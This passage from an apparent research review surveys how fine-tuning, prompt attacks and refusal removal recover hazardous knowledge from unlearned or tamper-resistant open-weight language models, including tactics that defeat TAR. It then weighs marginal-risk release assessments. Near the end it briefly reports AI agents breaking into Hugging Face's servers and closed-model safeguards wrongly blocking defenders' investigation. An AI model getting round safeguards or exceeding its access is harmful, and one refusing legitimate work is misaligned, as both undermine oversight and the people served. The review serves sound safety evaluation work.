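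Che and colleagues tested this by treating their prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. Across the 65 models, the milder attacks on the model itself (disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. To measure how useful this was, they tried to predict the best prompt-attack result on each model from its results under three other attacks. They repeatedly held out all the models made by one unlearning method, fitted the prediction on the rest, and checked it on the held-out models.

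Predictions from three prompt attacks accounted for about 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). When the three could include attacks on the model itself, R² rose to 0.82. That is a small improvement for an evaluator who already has several good prompt attacks, and predictions of the average prompt attack did not consistently improve. Che and colleagues think the experiment understates the benefit because the prompt attacks they were predicting closely resembled one another. Real attackers may use less familiar methods.

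The study makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning on WMDP texts gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team then tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which only the authors affiliated with the institute had seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65.

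These counts are weaker evidence than they look because the 65 models aren't independent. Nearly all of them are snapshots from eight unlearning runs on one base model, as Che and colleagues acknowledge when they decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. The five exceptions also show that a fine-tuning result is not a guaranteed upper bound. The team ran the two kinds of attack separately, so a prompt can elicit more than fine-tuning does. An evaluator who wants a figure that prompts can't exceed would at least have to apply the same prompts to the fine-tuned model, and even then a better prompt might exceed that figure.

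Łucki and colleagues adapted a standard prompt search to RMU and found a single prefix that raised their model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, an R of 73%. The best prompt attack that Che and colleagues tried on RMU gave an R of only 20%, while their best attack of any kind gave 71%. The two teams used different base models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that fine-tuning beat prompts so consistently in part because the prompts were weak. Finding the prefix required access to the weights of both the unlearned model and the base model, so an ordinary user of a private model couldn't have found it this way. Once someone has found such a prefix, however, others can use it without access to the weights.

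Fine-tuning can also underestimate the risk from long conversations. Che and colleagues repeated the study on nine models, most of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and included Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns. Fine-tuning results correlated with Cascade's success but didn't generally exceed it. A company that treated fine-tuning results as an upper limit would have underestimated what a persistent user could get from some of these models.

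The predictions may not carry over to other tests of dangerous knowledge either. Scores on the UK institute's own biology evaluation had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on WMDP-Bio. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, the results of most attacks on the model were little help in predicting its score on the institute's evaluation. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were partial exceptions.

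Fine-tuning is still a good test for a company to run on a private model, partly because it takes little compute. The team counted at least 5,120 runs of the model for one of the prompt searches, and no more than 16 passes for fine-tuning. If the recovered score is high, the model still has the knowledge and a future prompt could draw it out. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the company has also tried strong prompts and long conversations.

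### Whether newer methods change the result

Developers have published many unlearning methods since these studies. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main gradient-based families up to the middle of 2026 and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider this equivalence the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. A method could fall short of this demanding standard and still make recovery much harder.

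Some new methods do very well on ordinary tests but remain vulnerable to fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method of the same name and tests it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In one set of tests, BLADE scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines forgetting with retained ability, while RMU scored 0.43. Models treated with BLADE or the runner-up, PDU, did worse after the developers fine-tuned them on the forget set. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than recovery after fine-tuning on harmless text, because the forget set contains the answers and any model would learn something from it.

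Comparison with a retrained model shows how much of such a gain is ordinary learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison for its method, DareU, also on TOFU. After fine-tuning on the forget set, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the material. DareU resisted better, but still less well than the retrained model. This suggests that DareU removes more of the material than the older methods but not all of it.

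The most relevant improvement for hazardous knowledge is MCU, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds to existing unlearning methods and tests on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber. A common flaw in such comparisons is that a method can look robust because it removed little, which leaves the model less to regain through fine-tuning. To avoid this, the tests compared models with nearly identical scores before fine-tuning, and they measured recovery on questions left out of the fine-tuning. The models with MCU scored consistently lower after fine-tuning than those without it.

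Better unlearning methods can therefore reduce how much fine-tuning recovers. But the developers of MCU and DareU ran these tests themselves, and an attack designed for one method can easily miss the weaknesses of another. RMU withstood the standard prompt search in its developers' own tests, but it did not withstand a version that Łucki and colleagues adapted to the way RMU works.

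## The view that the cost of recovery is the right measure

Someone with enough text and computing time can teach a language model almost any subject, so recovering a capability after unlearning proves little by itself. On this view, evaluators should measure how much text and computing time the recovery took, and an unlearning method succeeds if recovery takes more than a likely attacker has.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the evaluation of safeguards to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The safe can still be opened, but the buyer knows what the rating covers.

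The comparison with a safe fails in one respect, because opening one safe does not open others, whereas someone who restores a dangerous capability to a downloadable model can post the restored weights online for everyone else to use for free. For a published model, the relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped person who might restore the capability and share it. The cost of recovery is a more useful measure for a company that lets customers fine-tune private copies, because each customer has to pay it again.

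### Recovery curves

Let A(b) be the highest score any attack can reach within a recovery budget b. Plotting A(b) against b gives a recovery curve. Using A(b) as the score in the residual fraction gives R(b), and the recovery cost is the smallest budget at which R(b) reaches a chosen level, such as 50% or 90%. No evaluator can run every attack, so a measured curve may lie below the true one. If the tested attacks need 1,000 steps to reach the chosen level, a better attack might need only 100.

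Measuring only one point on the curve can give the wrong ranking. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) developed BECON, a training method meant to slow later harmful fine-tuning, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They compared it with TAR and RepNoise by fine-tuning protected copies of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions for 5 to 100 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives the percentage of replies to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

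| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON looks best at 10 epochs and RepNoise looks best at 20. By 100 epochs, the three are within about 3 points of each other. This experiment measured willingness to help rather than knowledge, but recovery curves for knowledge could cross in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

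There is also a theory of why recovery is usually so fast at first. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along many others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* derives an approximate formula for how much of the change made by unlearning is reversed along direction k after T steps of fine-tuning:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction in 10 steps, it reverses only about 2% in the same 10 steps along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, and needs 1,000 steps to reach 90%. Most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant directions, where fine-tuning reverses changes fastest.

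MCU, an addition to unlearning based on this theory, steers the changes towards the minor directions. Its results on WMDP-Cyber, where the base model scored 57.6%, are mixed. Fine-tuning raised an RMU model from 28.7% to 54.6%, and adding MCU alone barely reduced the score after fine-tuning, to 53.9%. The best combination used MCU with a different unlearning method and a second protective technique. Fine-tuning raised its score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, an R of about 20%. Without MCU, the same combination reached 37.2%.

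### The tamper-resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose a way to reduce a whole curve to one number. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety is the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper-resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the product of the two:

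TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

where t is the fine-tuning step and T is the last one. All the published values are below 0.4, so the authors evidently count the whole run as having length 1. The TRI is then the average of the product over the run.

Two hypothetical models both start with a safety of 0.7, end at 0.4, and keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. Model A's safety stays at 0.7 through step 400, while model B's falls to 0.4 by step 100. Testing only at the start and end would not distinguish them. For model A, the product of safety and capability is 0.42 at the first five tests and 0.24 at the last. Joining the points with straight lines gives a TRI of 0.2 × (4 × 0.42 + 0.33) = 0.40. For model B, the TRI is 0.2 × (0.33 + 4 × 0.24) = 0.26.

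Multiplying by capability keeps a developer from earning a high score by wrecking the model. But the TRI doesn't measure the cost of recovery, because a model gets credit for lacking knowledge whether or not anyone removed it. A small model that never learned much biology makes many errors and so counts as safe. This may be why two small models with no added defence, Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), scored highest of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested.

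Differences between the larger models are hard to interpret. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, a defence against tampering, had a TRI of 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size had a TRI of 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the defended model better balanced, but changing the number of texts per fine-tuning step moved the undefended model's TRI by 0.022, which is more than the gap between the two models. They also used only 100 questions per test, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way.

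TAR came last, at 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it got about 92% of the WMDP-Bio questions wrong, while random guessing among four options would get about 75% wrong. Many of its outputs can't have been valid answers, so its high safety score partly reflects broken output.

### Filtering the hazardous text out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used the largest recovery budget in this literature in *Deep Ignorance*, where they tested models that had never been trained on most of the hazardous text. To filter the training data, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP-Bio forget set, then used a simple program to search every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents,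 could then judge the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model trained on all the data. The strong filter removed every document the term search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality portion used at the end. The weak filter applied the classifier to that final portion and removed only 5% of it. Neither filter measurably harmed the models' general abilities.

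For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the baseline. Circuit breaking scrambles the activations when the text is hazardous, and it is the approach behind RR, the method that topped Che and colleagues' ranking. Before any fine-tuning, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on a revised set of multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored slightly lower, at about chance, when the questions came without options.

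The team fine-tuned each model on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which contains almost none of the answers, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is strong evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

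The test ended at 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how much more an attacker would need. The 305 million tokens were two passes through the same documents, or about 150 million tokens of distinct text. The team also trained the baseline only until it scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A stronger model might infer more from the biology that remained, or learn faster from what an attacker supplied.

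Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams have filtered out toxic text without reliably making models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier used to filter training data in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A filter that flags fewer documents lets more hazardous ones through, and the model learns from them.

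Their alternative, which Anthropic researchers helped to develop, is selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer reserves a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled "forget" can change only those weights, and the model cannot use them on text labelled "retain". Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

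SGTM works even when some labels are missing because the reserved weights come to handle most of the unwanted subject. Unlabelled text on that subject then mainly changes those weights, so removing them also removes the knowledge. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a small bilingual model, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

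To measure how much training recovery takes, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the base model did. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion original training tokens, or about 137 million, and the last column compares the fine-tuning needed for recovery with that figure.

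| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed | Share of original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

Recovery after filtering or SGTM took about seven times as much text as recovery after RMU. It took nearly as much text as teaching the subject from scratch, which is what an evaluator would expect if little of it remained. The broader filter also removed all of medicine, chemistry and earth science, but this increased the text needed for recovery by only 8%. Recovery took the same amount of text after the broader filter as after SGTM, but SGTM did better over the first 150 steps.

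SGTM also made training about 6% less efficient, and part of its apparent robustness may come from the model being slightly weaker. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the recovery results apply to predicting encyclopedia articles about biology, not to answering questions about weapons.

*Distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another, can deepen the removal after ordinary unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a teacher unlearned with RMU or one of two other methods and a student that starts from random weights. Knowledge that remains in the teacher but never appears in its outputs has no obvious way to reach the student. The experiments, with students of up to 500 million weights, compared how fast the teacher, the student and a data-filtered model relearned language and arithmetic, which stood in for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien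 and colleagues cite the work as agreeing with their finding that data-filtered models resist tampering. Distillation takes a lot of compute, because each student took as many training steps as the original model.

A developer may also want to keep the knowledge for some users, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team is mostly from the company AE Studio and includes a researcher from Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer and steers the training on that subject towards it. Switching off a module removes its subject, so one training run can replace several separately filtered models. With four sensitive subjects, GRAM needed a fifth of the training that filtering required.

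Roland and colleagues measure capability as a "compute ratio". If a model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. Even filtering doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general language ability helps with every subject. In a test on children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM. On a larger, more realistic dataset with half the labels missing, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

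The recovery test fine-tuned models on 512 passages, or about 0.5 million tokens, from each removed subject. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, but it mostly reversed MaxEnt, a method that unlearns after training. Roland and colleagues say that this budget represents a limited adversary, and that a much larger budget should partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

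They also found that resistance grew as they scaled the models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but this is partly due to the test's design. The budget stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew with the model, so the test was relatively weaker for larger models. If every model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, as their 800-million-weight model was, the budget equalled about 20% of the smallest model's original text on each subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

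### The dispute over TAR

Two estimates of recovery cost can differ widely for the same safeguard, as they do for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, first scramble the model's activations on hazardous text, then train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues report that the developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning after testing TAR against 28 adversaries. Most were variations on ordinary fine-tuning.

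Qi and colleagues tested the public TAR model with runs of 1,000 steps and recovered most of its score on WMDP-Bio. They began with three of the developers' own attacks and the developers' code. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. For each attack, the best run scored above 60%. If the base model's score is the 70% that Che and colleagues measured, R is at least 78%.

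The reported results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had measured correctly but had sampled only one of many widely varying outcomes. An attacker can repeat a failed run and keep the best result, so the average cost of recovery is the cost of one run divided by its chance of success. If one run in five succeeds, TAR multiplies the attacker's cost by about five.

The way the fine-tuning began mattered even more. In the runs that failed, the first few steps changed the weights drastically, which Qi and colleagues suspect broke the model before it could relearn anything. When they started more gently and reduced the step size later, the attack worked consistently. Replacing the developers' training program with a standard one also made the attacks more reliable. TAR may therefore have protected the knowledge mainly by making fine-tuning unstable, which an experienced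 attacker would know how to correct.

Two further results suggest that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone largely restored the score. An earlier version of the TAR model needed no fine-tuning. Its score rose from chance to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. The later version fixed this weakness but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

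Part of the disagreement is about how to report results. The developers emphasised TAR's good average result across the 28 adversaries, although they had found that one common, cheaper form of fine-tuning largely broke it. An average helps predict what happens when ordinary users fine-tune a model for their own purposes. But someone trying to recover dangerous knowledge will choose the attack that works, so a security claim has to rest on the worst result.

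This also helps to explain why only one of nine fine-tuning runs by Che and colleagues raised their TAR model's score by more than 10 points. TAR makes many runs fail, so an evaluator who tries a few settings only once each can easily conclude that it is robust. RepNoise had a similar weakness. Repeating its developers' test with shuffled data sometimes removed the protection entirely, and fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

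### Budgets from 60 samples to 300 million tokens

Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON on hazardous knowledge, using Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 63% with NPO alone, but to only 36% with BECON added. Given the base score of 64.4% from Łucki and colleagues, adding BECON lowered R from about 96% to 28%, a large improvement at that budget. But *Deep Ignorance* used about 400 times as many documents, and the table shows how widely budgets vary.

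| Source | Fine-tuning text | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Forget set | 60 samples |
| Łucki and colleagues | Forget set, retain set or Wikipedia | 1,000 texts |
| Roland and colleagues | The removed subject | 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Mostly biology | 500 steps, at most about 8 million tokens |
| Qi and colleagues (TAR) | Forget set or retain set | 1,000 steps per run |
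| Shilov and colleagues | Half biology, half other subjects | 350 steps, 92 million biology tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Forget set | 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens |

Two models can both be called "robust to relearning" even though one withstood training on hundreds of times more text than the other. Counting training steps doesn't make the results comparable, because each team chooses how much text goes into a step. Tokens are a better unit, but a token count leaves out how closely the text relates to the lost knowledge and how many runs the attacker tried. A usable claim gives all three, along with the score reached. For instance, another evaluator can check and extend the claim that "R stayed below 30% after 60 forget-set samples".

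Computing time may not be an attacker's main constraint. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data is the more likely obstacle, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000. The $200,000 figure is a weak guide, because much of it presumably went to experts for writing and checking questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

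The data an attacker would need is still a good reason to prefer filtering to suppression. An attacker can undo RMU or TAR with ordinary biology texts that cost almost nothing, but has to find text that contains the missing knowledge to restore it to a filtered model.

An attacker who has found the right paper may not need to fine-tune at all. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, each meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. They then gave the tested models the relevant passage along with the questions, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering made the models much worse at using the passage, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

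## The view that only the added danger matters

Publishing a model does little harm if everyone could already do the same things without it. So developers deciding whether to release a model often ask how much harm it could add, at worst, beyond what people can already do with other models and the internet. They call this added harm marginal risk.

In the notation used for recovery curves, the capability that a release adds at a recovery budget b is

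Δ(b) = A_new(b) − A_existing(b)

where A_new(b) is the highest score anyone can get from the new model and A_existing(b) is the highest they can get without it. The base model doesn't appear in the formula, so Δ can lead to a very different verdict from the residual fraction R. Fine-tuning brought the RMU version of Zephyr-7B back to 62.4% on WMDP-Bio, an R of 95%, which counts as a failure of unlearning. But anyone can download Llama-3-8B, which Che and colleagues measured at 70% before any attack. Judged by that score, publishing the Zephyr model today would add nothing. The opposite can happen with a very strong model. On a hard test where every other model is close to chance, even an R of 20% could be a serious addition.

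Supporters of this view also don't need to settle whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches it again, because the attacker ends up with the same capability either way.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI developed the method for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) that it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it.

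In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than the unlearning studies allow.

The team first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and to do well on a mixture of expert datasets, including the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. In a test of unlearning, this training would be information injection, because it adds the knowledge the test is meant to detect. The team did it deliberately, since a real attacker could do the same. For cybersecurity,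 they trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

To judge whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached the High level, the team compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below that level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, which the team ran with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically to do so.

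The cybersecurity training achieved very little. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to draw out more capability, but none added more than four percentage points.

They also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it led DeepSeek's R1, which also had web access, by 3 to 5 points. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The team didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated A_existing and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They concluded that the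 release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. OpenAI cites this result as one reason for releasing the model.

The study is also relevant to data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Stricter filtering succeeded in *Deep Ignorance*. The two results are compatible because halving a dataset may leave a model with plenty of text to learn from.

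A more serious problem for the conclusion is that Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed. They acknowledge that doing so might have added capability that reinforcement learning could not. This is an obvious attack on a filtered model, so their "worst case" probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

### What outside reviewers asked for

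Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method. One was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) describes its assignment as deliberately narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to the confidential draft but did not change its conclusions.

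METR made 17 recommendations and later checked which of them OpenAI had followed.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing more capability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counts nine. The difference may be a recommendation that METR regards as only partly met.

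METR marked six recommendations as urgent, and the most useful of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested every model again. o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA alone could have determined whether a model counted as High. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, described the resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported results that help distinguish refusal from lack of ability.

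OpenAI only partly met the urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had pre-registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. The relative half of OpenAI's argument is therefore much easier to check than the absolute half, because anyone can download gpt-oss and its rivals and repeat the comparison. Nobody outside the company can confirm that gpt-oss falls below the unpublished thresholds.

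### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released a much larger open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning tests and describes its own three-part assessment.

The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, as well as more ordinary misuse and harmful content in images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested the model. FAR.AI covered weapons and cybersecurity, Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Of the four, only FAR.AI's work directly concerns the hazardous capabilities that unlearning targets.

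The last part was a fine-tuning study meant to show the worst case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) refers to versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company does not describe training the model to be better at biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's study. Removing refusals shows what the model already knows, but an attacker with money and data could also train it to become more capable.

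Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling posed no "risk of material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". It gave no scores from the fine-tuning study, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the company would have considered material.

The company recognises that matching existing models isn't enough. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make a harmful capability easier to use. Test scores can miss such differences, since two models with the same score may differ greatly in who can run them.

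### From test scores to practical help

Both companies mostly measured added danger by comparing test scores, but a high score may not translate into practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. The internet-only group is the baseline for measuring marginal risk.

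Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

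By then, leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. In the laboratory, the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. There are also signs of a modest benefit, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. A pooled analysis of the tasks, devised after the trial, estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that these models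 did not enable most novices to do the whole job, but weak evidence that they added nothing.

The benefit is much clearer when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Developers who base a release decision only on such tasks could greatly overestimate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

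Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, conclude from a set of examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Examples can show that a model gives relevant guidance, but measuring how much more people achieve with it requires a comparison group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had one, but its participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get more from the same model. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so it can't show that a model released in late 2026 would add as little.

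### When the baseline moves

The most serious problem with marginal risk is that A_existing keeps rising. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Less than a year later, Inkling's model card compared Inkling on general benchmarks with their successors, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says its newer Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models but beats some of them in some kinds of work. A model that would have added a lot of danger in August 2025 might add none now, even though it is no safer.

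The baseline can change within weeks. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small 15 days after Inkling and reached the same verdict about both. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) already lists Inkling among the open models in its general benchmarks. The smaller model matches or beats Inkling on several reasoning tests and can run with 180 GB of graphics memory, compared with 600 GB for Inkling. But it scored only 20.6% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 43.9% for Inkling. Evaluators who compare the two models on reasoning could therefore disagree with those who compare them on knowledge about which is more dangerous.

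Small additions can also add up. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of hazardous capability. A gap that small is hard to tell from chance, since some of OpenAI's results had margins of error of several points. Ten such releases could raise the best available score by 30 points, and each developer could truthfully report that its model had added almost nothing. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the baseline doesn't come back down.

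Recent work at the research organisation RAND suggests that the baseline is already high. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says in a RAND interview that her team found several open-weight models quite comparable in capability to leading models. Removing their safeguards was, in her words, "pretty trivial and low-cost". This supports the claim that one more open model may add little danger, but it also shows how much danger earlier releases have already added. Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is only a small part of carrying out an attack, and that the risk is hard to test from beginning to end. She also says, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that most dangerous thresholds in biology have not yet been crossed.

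Evaluators may not know the baseline very well either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. A developer that wants to compare worst cases will often have to test its rivals' models itself, which OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do.

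### The reply, and what it requires

Supporters reply that withholding a model that adds no danger protects nobody, because an attacker can use another one, while defenders and researchers lose a useful tool. For example, CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on some closed models had mistaken their work for an attack.

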